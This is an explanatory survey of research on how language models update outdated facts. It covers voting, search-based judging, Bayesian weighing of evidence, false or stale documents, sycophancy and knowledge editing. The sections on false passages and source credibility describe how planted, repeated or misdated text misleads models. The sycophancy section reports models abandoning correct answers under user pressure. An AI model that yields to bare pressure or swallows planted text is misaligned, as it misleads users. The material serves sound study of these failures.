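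### Training a model to agree with itself

Voting on an answer doesn't change the model itself. Some training methods, however, use the vote as a reward, which lets developers train on questions without known answers. If the majority answer is wrong, this training makes the model more likely to give it.

*SIMIT* (2026) proves this for one form of the method, in which only the majority answer earns a reward. When that answer is wrong, the training update lowers the probability of the right answer. Suppose a round of training triples the odds of "Wolf" in the partly updated model. The share of the correct answer, "Shapiro", then falls from 30% to 12.5%.

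*SIMIT* shows that, with exact optimization and a fixed update strength, repeating the procedure changes nothing after the first round, so the loss need not keep growing. The paper also shows that an answer with a clear majority is likely to keep it throughout training, which is useful when that answer is right but would also preserve an outdated one. These results are mathematical, and the paper is about models that work with images, so the size of the effect on changed facts is unknown.

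Altinisik and colleagues use consistency more carefully. Their training examples show a model answering a question, answering a related one, and then answering the first question again. If the first and last answers disagree, the model learns to decline. They compare the answers with known correct ones and discard any example in which a wrong answer stayed consistent. They also stop the model from learning the wrong answers that remain in the examples.

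This avoids rewarding a repeated error, provided that the reference answers are up to date. It also means that the training examples include no wrong answers that pass the check, such as outdated ones, so the model is not trained to doubt them.

### Agreement with other models and other facts

Since a model can repeat its mistakes, developers may check its answers with a second model. This works fairly well for fixed facts. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

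Different models are likely to share outdated answers much more often than trivia mistakes. A repeated trivia mistake often comes from something particular to one model, but every model trained before January 2023 is likely to answer "Wolf" for the same reason, so five such models can agree and all be wrong. Models also share some errors on older facts. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on past stock market prices, but both failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

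No study appears to have varied the age of models' training data and measured how often the models agree on outdated answers. A developer could still use training cutoffs to interpret disagreements between models. If two older models name Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor and a newer one names Shapiro, a majority vote returns Wolf, but ordering the answers by cutoff suggests that the governor changed.

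Another kind of check compares a claim with its consequences. If Shapiro is governor, he can veto state bills. A model that has learned he is governor may still answer "Wolf" when asked who has that power, and the checker will find a contradiction. If the checker keeps whichever name fits more of the model's other answers, and most of those still assume Wolf is governor, it will reject the correct update.

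Li and Goyal found this pattern in their trained models. In one invented update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival stopped taking private sponsorship. When asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, a model listed the festival first. On 60 indirect questions of this kind, 78% to 85% of the responses implied the old fact and at most 3% implied the new one. Li and Goyal chose only updates that both models had identified correctly when asked directly.

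The contradiction is still useful because it shows that the model's beliefs conflict. The checker goes wrong when it automatically treats the claim that disagrees with the others as the error, because just after an update, that claim will often be the newest one.

### Searching instead of voting

An outdated model can also penalize correct updates when it judges another model's answers. If a newer model correctly answers "Shapiro", an outdated judge may call the answer wrong ten times out of ten, and a vote among those verdicts will also be wrong.

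In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) compared such votes with a judge that searches the web. This judge writes a search query, summarizes the top three results, notes what is still missing, and writes a better query. After three rounds, it decides whether the answer is right. They measured agreement with three human markers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, except in the vote of three models.

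| Way of judging | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three different models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Three rounds of search | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search did better than a vote over ten model calls. The full system also makes ten calls, so its advantage over the vote doesn't come from more calls. It takes about 26 seconds per answer, though, compared with 3 seconds for a single search. With the weakest of three search engines, kappa on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70, which is still well above the vote.

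These two datasets mostly test ambiguous questions and questions that combine several facts. On FreshQA, Badshah and colleagues only compared judges with search to judges without it. Search raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 70% to 91% when it judged GPT-3.5's answers, and from 59% to 78% when it judged its own. They did not run the ten-verdict vote on FreshQA, so they did not measure how voting performs when facts have changed.

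The judges without search also erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. In one example, a model answered that Félix Hernández pitched baseball's most recent perfect game, in 2012, but the search found one that Domingo Germán pitched in 2023. In this study, at least, approving outdated answers was probably a bigger problem than rejecting correct updates.

### When should new evidence overrule the majority?

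Developers can also combine the two approaches by voting after a search. If the search returns a report of Shapiro's inauguration, most sampled answers will probably be "Shapiro", and the vote will remove the occasional "Wolf". With retrieval, Llama chose the new fact on 82% of Li and Goyal's questions and the old one on 16%. Li and Goyal did not test voting, and there appears to be no test of voting after a search on changed facts.

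The benefit depends on what the search finds. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies cases where a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a genuine but outdated document. If all 11 samples read the same old page, their votes rest on one piece of evidence, and they may agree on "Wolf" even if the model knows about Shapiro.

Giving each sample a different document, with its date attached, would make the votes more independent. But a majority vote would still favor the old answer, because eight years of pages name Wolf. Sorting the answers by the date of their source would show "Wolf" up to January 2023 and "Shapiro" afterward. The system could then follow the newer sources, even if there are fewer of them.

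In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied this question in competition math. For each of 150 problems, they took a majority vote over 16 responses from each of three reasoning models. They then collected eight more answers and replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number of cases.

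When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing between those responses could have fixed the other 57% of cases. A fully outdated model is the extreme case, because "Shapiro" never appears in its samples.

More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the vote, but having the model write computer programs worked better. When at least six of eight programs agreed on a new answer, replacing the vote with that answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. When only five had to agree, the replacements corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases but introduced 0.7.

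A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 errors per 100 cases, but the two models together did not clearly beat the better one alone. This suggests that, for changed facts, a developer who has a model with a later cutoff should usually start with its answer instead of letting older models outvote it.

Running a program gives the model a result it did not get by reasoning alone, and a dated document can do the same for a fact. Unlike a correct calculation, though, a page that was accurate last year may now be wrong. Six agreeing programs can be a good reason to change a math answer, but six agreeing web pages are a good reason to change "Wolf" to "Shapiro" only if they describe the period in the question.

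## How should a model weigh new evidence against what it remembers?

When a search result or a user contradicts a model's remembered answer, the model has to decide how much to revise that answer. Researchers call a disagreement between a model's built-in knowledge and its context a *knowledge conflict*. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues found that models readily accept coherent evidence that contradicts what they remember. The same year, Kevin Wu and colleagues showed in *ClashEval* that false documents can lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right.

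### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, is simplest when written in odds. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

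Take the football club that has changed its coach twice in five years. Eighteen months after its training cutoff, a model reads a report that names a new coach. Suppose such a report is 20 times more likely if the club has changed its coach than if it hasn't. If the model is still 95% confident in the name it remembers, the odds of a change are 5 to 95 before it reads the report and 100 to 95 afterwards. That is a 51% chance of a change, so an ordinary news story leaves the model undecided.

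But the model should have lowered its confidence before it read anything. At this club's rate of change, 95% confidence should have fallen to about 52% after 18 months. The odds of a change are then 48 to 52, and the same report raises them to 960 to 52, or 95%. (For simplicity, this counts every way the remembered name could be wrong as a change.)

The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence. The middle row is an office that changes hands about once in 20 years.

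| Confidence in the remembered answer | Chance of change after a weak claim (ratio 2) | After one report (ratio 20) | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, no discount for age | 10% | 51% | 95% |
| 88%, slow-changing office | 21% | 73% | 98% |
| 52%, football coach | 65% | 95% | 99.7% |

A model that skips the discount needs two independent reports to become as sure as it should have been after one. The last column multiplies by 20 twice, which is correct only if the reports are independent. If two newspapers reprint the same agency story, the second adds almost no evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying the ratios for related observations counts the same evidence more than once.

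Recent models can calculate how much new evidence should change a probability when they have the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models the starting probability of each of several invented protein classes, the chances of each test result and a series of results. Without step-by-step reasoning, none of five open models computed the probabilities accurately. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote and ran a simulation that matched the reference calculation.

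A model has to estimate how often a news report like the one it is reading would appear if nothing had changed, because reports don't come with likelihood ratios. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests one way to do this for forecasts. A language model rates, from 0 to 10, how typical the new information would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate request, it rates the same information assuming the event won't happen. These ratings replace a probability, which is harder for models to give.

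### False documents

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how models handle documents that may be false. It used 3,629 dated questions like those Almeida and colleagues collected. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages for each question, none of which named a source. One supported the right answer, one supported a plausible false answer, and one left the answer out. Six models answered the questions about recent events, and five of them also answered the questions about older events. The models answered each question first without a passage and then with each of the three.

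About half the questions concerned events after the models' cutoffs, from November 2024 to April 2026. The baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted 72% of the planted false answers and GPT-4.1-mini 94%, with the other four models in between.

Without a passage, the models answered at most 10% of these questions correctly, so they had almost no knowledge to weigh against what a passage said. Most news reports about such events are true, so accepting one is usually reasonable, and these rates don't show that the models reasoned badly. But the models showed almost no ability to tell true passages from false ones. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer for 87% of the true passages and the planted answer for 92% of the false ones. Only o4-mini followed true passages more often than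 false ones, at 86% versus 81%.

Memory gave the five models tested some protection on events from January 2020 to April 2024, which came before their training cutoffs. Another prompt, *Verify*, told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its answer mainly on that passage. This prompt made the results worse on both kinds of passage.

| Model | False answers adopted: baseline → *Verify* | Right answers with a true passage: baseline → *Verify* |
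|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

The rate at which the models adopted false answers rose most on questions they had answered correctly without a passage. When the passages were true, the models lost accuracy mostly because they declined to answer.

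Both failures could occur on the same question. When asked which caucus the members of Congress Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini answered correctly under the baseline prompt, whether it was given the true passage or the false one. Under *Verify*, it adopted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage, but declined to answer when the true passage named the America First Caucus. Both failures occurred on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly with each passage under the baseline prompt.

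*Verify* combines a request to check with a rule about which source takes priority. Lai and Huang tested the rule alone on 902 of the post-cutoff questions. Adoption of false answers rose in all five models tested, and in o4-mini it went from 82% to 97%. Adding the check, as *Verify* does, helped some models a lot and others very little. Adoption fell from 97% to 79% in Llama 4 Maverick, below its baseline of 91%, but only from 97% to 96% in o4-mini. The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority, though the prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

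Another prompt included a warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and an instruction for the model to trust its own knowledge first. On the older events, it restored 82% to 99% of the correct answers that *Verify* had replaced with false ones, depending on the model. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline. On the 902 newer questions, it lowered the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers to 75%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

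This prompt is a poor choice for facts that change. Most *FutureBench* questions are about single events, such as whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020, and a model that remembers the right answer should keep it. But the prompt also says that a passage contradicting the model's knowledge is probably wrong. That could lead Llama-2 to reject a genuine report of Shapiro's inauguration because it remembers Wolf as governor. A model should give more weight to memory for the 2020 nomination and to a recent report for the current governor. Discounting memory by age makes that distinction without a fixed rule about which source to trust.

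### Evidence from users

*Sycophancy* here means giving in to a user who has given no evidence, often by abandoning a correct answer. Developers try to train it away, but a model that learns to keep its answer when users push back may also resist a justified correction.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how four small open models responded to pressure to abandon a right answer and to evidence against a wrong one. The questions covered common misconceptions, facts about lesser-known people and things, fact-checking and math. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one. In another version, the user presented the note's content as a personal opinion.

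| Model | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the note was framed as opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often after a note. Training it to accept evidence on math questions made it correct mistakes 15 points more often but also give in 12 points more often.

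Training on both goals at once improved both behaviors in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It did so for three of the four models on the questions about lesser-known people and things, which most resemble the governor question. On those questions, Llama 3.1's rate of yielding fell by 47 points, and its rate of making corrections after a note rose by 14 points. So the trade-off is common, but developers can sometimes avoid it. In these tests the notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly on updating.

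Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the trade-off arises because models treat any claim in the context as evidence, and that sycophancy occurs when models give a user's bare claim too much weight. They tested this on multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, adding a sentence that endorsed a wrong option and varying who made the claim.

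The models followed claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than claims from users. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When a user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. This is roughly how a likelihood ratio should work, although every claim in the test was false. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party, which doesn't fit this pattern.

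Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users mainly to win approval, in which case they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. They told the models either that the user would read the reply or that only a private grader would. The user's mistake had about the same effect either way, and separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases.

The model that was more resistant to users was also more resistant to better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. A test that measured only sycophancy would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though it seldom accepted good corrections.

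The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. They chose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, using only examples in which the model yielded to a user, and set them to zero. The models yielded less and kept about the same general abilities, but they also followed trustworthy sources less often, even when the sources were right. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using examples with trustworthy sources instead, about a third were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, 70% to 85% were the same. Yielding to users and following trustworthy sources therefore depend partly on the same weights, and developers may be able to use the weights that differ to train one behavior without the other.

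Neither study tested facts that changed after the models' cutoffs. A user's claim about such a fact deserves more weight than a claim about a math problem. A user in 2024 who says that Shapiro is governor has probably seen the news, which an older model's training data can't include. In the coach example, even a weak claim with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance of a change from 48% to 65%, which doesn't settle the answer but is a good reason to search.

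### Revising a forecast a little at a time

Many news items should change a model's confidence without changing its answer. A report that a coach has lost five matches in a row makes a dismissal more likely, but the coach still has the job. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested these smaller revisions in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and dated news items. The questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. One was whether the US Senate would weaken or eliminate the filibuster before January 3, 2029.

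Six small open models each estimated the probability of an event as of the question's date, then again after seeing a later headline. The researchers compared each revision with the change in the average human forecast over the same period. They didn't use the final outcome, because an unlikely event happening doesn't show that forecasters should have expected it earlier.

The researchers conclude that models often revise their forecasts in the right direction but by too little. Their figures give little support for the claim about direction. The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the human average in only 22% to 35% of cases, counting "unchanged" as a third direction. When the researchers asked only which way the headline should move the forecast, the best model matched the human direction in 49% of cases.

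The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. They answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10, while the human average could move by a fraction of a point, and even the smallest movement counted. A model that sensibly stayed at 6 after a minor headline would usually be marked wrong. The headlines were also matched to forecasters' comments automatically, so the forecasters may have been reacting to something else.

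More news didn't help the best model, whose agreement on direction fell from 49% to 44% when it received every headline since the question opened. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new headlines similar weight. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of 2026.

Models can also revise too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model tested overreacted to new data, and the first batch of results seemed to overwrite most of each model's prior beliefs. An instruction to trust new evidence more would worsen this overreaction, though it would help models that revise too little.

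That study checks for both errors using a property of Bayes' rule. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The same check works for facts that change. If news reports keep lowering a model's confidence that the coaches it remembers still have their jobs, the model was too confident before reading the reports. A model that dismisses material from after its cutoff as fiction could pass this check because it never revises. A developer therefore also needs to test whether the model accepts genuine updates. The check requires recording confidence after each document. *BayesBench* (2026) finds that accuracy at the end of a conversation can hide irrational steps along the way.

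### Source, date and corroboration

A model that readily accepts true updates will also accept false ones that look the same. Making it more resistant to updates makes it accept fewer of both. Accepting false updates is a security problem whenever an outsider can put text in front of a model, for example by editing a web page that it may retrieve.

The likelihood ratio of a report depends on its source. Suppose reports of a new coach appear for 80% of clubs that have changed their coach and, by mistake, for 4% of clubs that haven't. The ratio is 80/4, or 20. If anyone can post to the site, and forged reports appear for 40% of the clubs with no change, the ratio falls to 2. The same report should then leave the model 65% sure of a change instead of 95%, even if that report is genuine.

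Models take a claim's source into account, but repetition can outweigh it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favored it over a single table from a government agency.

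The repeated table shifted the models' probabilities by an average of 30 points, almost as much as the 34-point shift from a matching table sent by a different user. Naming both users above a single table shifted them by only 6. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and little to the number of people behind it, so copying text is an easy way to mislead them.

Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. Step-by-step reasoning might also have helped, but the models answered without it. Software could remove duplicates before the model reads them, but Schuster and colleagues point out that this is harder with real documents, where the same claim appears in different words.

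Dates alone had little effect on whether models followed outdated documents in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, which kept the retrieved documents identical and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. Large models did much better when a document stated the period for which it was valid. "Tom Wolf, governor from January 2015 to January 2023" is therefore safer than a page dated 2022 that calls Wolf the governor.

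The same study tested software that ranks documents by relevance and recency before the model sees them, and found that wrong dates could make the software favor outdated documents. Whoever writes a page can put any date on it, so where possible a system should rely on a date the writer doesn't control, such as the date a search engine first recorded the page.

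## What does editing a fact inside a model do to its other judgments?

A document in the context updates a model only for the request that contains it. *Knowledge editing* changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question without the document. A developer could use it to make Llama-2 name Shapiro as governor without retraining the whole model. But the weights that produce the governor's name also help produce other answers, so an edit can change judgments the developer didn't mean to change.

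### How an edit works

*Locate-and-edit* methods look for the weights that store a fact and rewrite them. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. ROME treats one layer of the network as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the pattern of activations that arises when the model reads the subject, such as "Pennsylvania", and the value holds what the model has stored about that subject. ROME finds the activations that contribute most to the answer, then changes the layer's weights to insert a new key-value pair (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, 2025).

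If W is the layer's grid of weights and k is the key, the layer returns Wk. To make it return a new value v, the simplest change, for a key of length 1, is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The key k now returns exactly v. The value for any other key of length 1 shifts by the change in k's value multiplied by that key's overlap with k. If the keys for Pennsylvania and Ohio overlap by 0.6, Ohio's value moves 60% as much as Pennsylvania's. ROME's full formula uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce these shifts but doesn't eliminate them.

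MEMIT, from the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a 2024 successor, starts from a sample of keys for facts that should stay the same and removes the part of the change that would affect them. This step is called null-space projection, and Reddy and Kuo (2025) credit it in *CaseEdit* with reducing interference between facts. Facts unlike those in the sample are less protected.

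A *fine-tuning edit* trains the model on the new answer without first searching for where the fact is stored. It often uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, explain why such an edit can affect more than the intended fact. The usual training objective rewards only the probability of the new answer. If "Shapiro" rises from 10% to 90%, the other names must share the remaining 10%, and the objective doesn't control how it is divided. Training also keeps raising the new answer's probability toward 100% long after it is the most likely answer. Over thousands of edits, these uncontrolled changes add up. Jeong and colleagues' method stops raising the probability at 85% and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other words.

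### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually check three things after an edit. *Edit success* is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question. *Generalization* is whether it still gives that answer when the question is reworded, such as "Who heads Pennsylvania's state government?" *Locality* is whether answers to unrelated questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, stay the same.

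These tests leave out questions whose answers should change as a result of the edit, such as who can veto Pennsylvania's bills. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, reviewed the original experiments for 12 editing methods and found such questions in only two. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that edited models with near-perfect scores on the usual tests were still prone to producing the old answer.

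### Consequences that do not follow

When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and his country of residence changed too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such implied changes *ripple effects*. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a separate network to turn each correction into a weight change. Their questions covered logical consequences, combinations of the new fact with other facts, and related facts that should stay the same. They counted only edits that succeeded and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

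Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. The models in these tests are old, but *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in newer ones. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the inserted answer 99% of the time, but its answers to questions about the fact's consequences matched the edit only 58% of the time. It kept 42% of its answers to unrelated questions.

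Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on an early Llama model and found that the model gave the original answer in only about a fifth of them. In 45% it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong name or unrelated text. Admitting ignorance is the safest of these failures, since it may prompt a search.

Edits to facts about well-known subjects were especially unlikely to carry over to the facts that follow from them. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more facts attached to them. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues similarly found in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* that editing may cause extensive side effects when a subject has links to many objects or is firmly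 embedded in the model. The facts that people ask about most are therefore likely to be among the riskiest to edit. Editing the current year similarly changes the year a model states but not the verb tenses it uses.

### Loss of general ability

A single edit can damage the whole model. In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, one ROME edit was enough to make a model collapse. The risk grows with the number of edits, and keeping a model current would take thousands.

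Jeong and colleagues applied 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. They measured general ability by averaging scores on five tests, including school math, exam questions and translation.

| Method | Edit success | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
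| LocFT-BF (fine-tuning) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD (fine-tuning) | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

When tested on edits from CounterFact, a collection of false facts, the editing method LocFT-BF made almost every edit successfully but also changed 98% of the model's answers to unrelated questions. Another method, KLOD, preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but still changed more than half of the unrelated answers. The damage was milder on ZsRE, another question set, where KLOD left 86% of unrelated answers unchanged.

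The main tests probably overstate how well some editing methods work. They give the model the earlier words of the correct answer while it predicts the later ones, which doesn't happen in real use.

### Confidence in the new fact

Even a successful edit may leave a model overconfident or underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues tested ROME, MEND and IKE (which puts new facts in the prompt) on ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to its answers with how often those answers matched the edit.

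A signed version of expected calibration error shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by keeping the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 70% but 85% of them are right, the score is −0.15, and the model is *underconfident*. On reworded questions, the editing methods ROME and IKE made most models more underconfident. Results for a third method, MEND, were erratic, perhaps because its edits often failed.

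Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods are designed only to make the new answer the most probable one, not to make its probability match the model's accuracy. This explains IKE's similar result less easily, because IKE doesn't change any weights. Training on human preferences usually makes models overconfident, which partly offset the underconfidence from editing in chat models. This offset was accidental, so developers can't count on it for every fact.

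Confidence in an edited fact can also fade as other edits follow. With AlphaEdit, Reddy and Kuo taught a small Llama model unusual uses for household objects, such as tightening screws with a butter knife. As they added up to 200 unrelated edits, the probability of the new answer gradually fell, though not enough to reverse the correction. A system that looks up low-confidence answers would then check its newest facts most often, which wastes some searches but is fairly harmless.

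Developers may also want a model to hold an inserted fact with less than full confidence, for instance when reports of a coach's dismissal are unconfirmed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that editing the probability a model gives to an answer doesn't necessarily change the confidence it states in words. Most editing methods don't allow for partial confidence. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, propose one that accepts several answers with a probability for each. They developed it for questions people disagree on, so its value for changing facts is untested.

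### Choosing between memory and a document

An edited model still has to weigh documents against its memory, including on subjects that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether edits affect how it does this. He applied 1,000 edits from CounterFact to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew with confidence.

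For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's memory. The others all named the same alternative answer, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a claim with unsupported authority. He then measured how strongly the model preferred the alternative:

M = log P(alternative) − log P(remembered answer)

If the model gives the alternative a 20% probability and the remembered answer 60%, M is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. M is far from zero when the model strongly favors one answer and near zero when it gives the two similar probabilities.

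M rose for some facts and fell for others, so its average was a poor summary. The clearest change was in its spread. After 1,000 edits with a gentle form of LoRA, the standard deviation of M on false claims fell by 36%, which means the model was treating different facts more alike.

A smaller spread would be harmless if the model were still most confident where it was right. To check this, Anand used a *risk-coverage curve*. He ranked the model's choices by confidence and calculated the error rate for the most confident few, then for larger and larger shares. The area under the curve is the average of those error rates. Suppose a model makes four choices and only the least confident is wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, averaging about 6%. If only the most confident choice is wrong, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, averaging 52%. The model is 75% accurate in both cases, but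 its confidence is a useful signal of when to search or ask for help only in the first.

After the gentle edits, the area rose by 0.107, and the error rate among the most confident quarter of choices rose from 0.217 to 0.342. Overall error rose far less, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of the harm. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 0.6275.

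Any change to the weights might have this effect, so Anand also added random noise to the same layers. In one control, the noise was as large as the edits. In others, he increased the noise in five steps to see how much harm general damage causes. *Perplexity* in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in risk-coverage area |
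|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise as large as the edits | 0.6250 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Strongest noise | 0.3725 | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| Gentle LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.6275 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.6050 | 11.5 | 0.102 |

The MEMIT result is more convincing than the gentle LoRA result, which Anand treats as the cleanest because its exam score did not move. Gentle LoRA tripled the model's perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much caused about four-fifths as much harm. MEMIT barely raised perplexity. Compared with noise that did slightly more damage to the exam score, it also reduced the spread of M much further, by 0.37 of its original size (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45). The identical exam scores for gentle LoRA are also weaker evidence than they look, because all the reported scores are multiples of 1/400, which suggests a test of only 400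 questions.

In another control, Anand trained the model on the same edits with the answers shuffled between facts. With a more aggressive version of LoRA, 100 shuffled edits reduced the spread as much as 100 real ones, so he attributes that version's result to fine-tuning in general. He lists no shuffled run for the gentle method, so its effect may also come from fine-tuning on short statements, whatever facts they contain, though the harm to a developer would be the same.

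Gentle LoRA made the model rely more on its memory, whereas MEMIT made it slightly more likely to accept claims in documents. An instruction to trust documents more, or less, would therefore not restore what either edited model had lost.

Anand also tested the models with a search system that gave each one the same three passages per question, one correct, one stale and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 0.592 for the unedited model to 0.471 after gentle LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT. Real searches seldom return such an even conflict, so the drop in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Ranking five versions of the model by their change in risk-coverage area correctly predicted their order by accuracy in this test. Predictions about individual facts were less reliable. The value of M after editing helped predict which questions the gentle LoRA model would get wrong (AUROC 0.70),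 but was close to chance for MEMIT (0.51).

Some editing methods destroyed the model. Anand tested five pairings of model and method, including two on Mistral-7B, and three fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout. But Jeong and colleagues measured 0% edit success for AlphaEdit on the same Qwen model after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The two studies used different numbers of edits, but they also measured success differently. Anand's test appears to check only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, which can be true even in a model that can no longer write a sensible reply.

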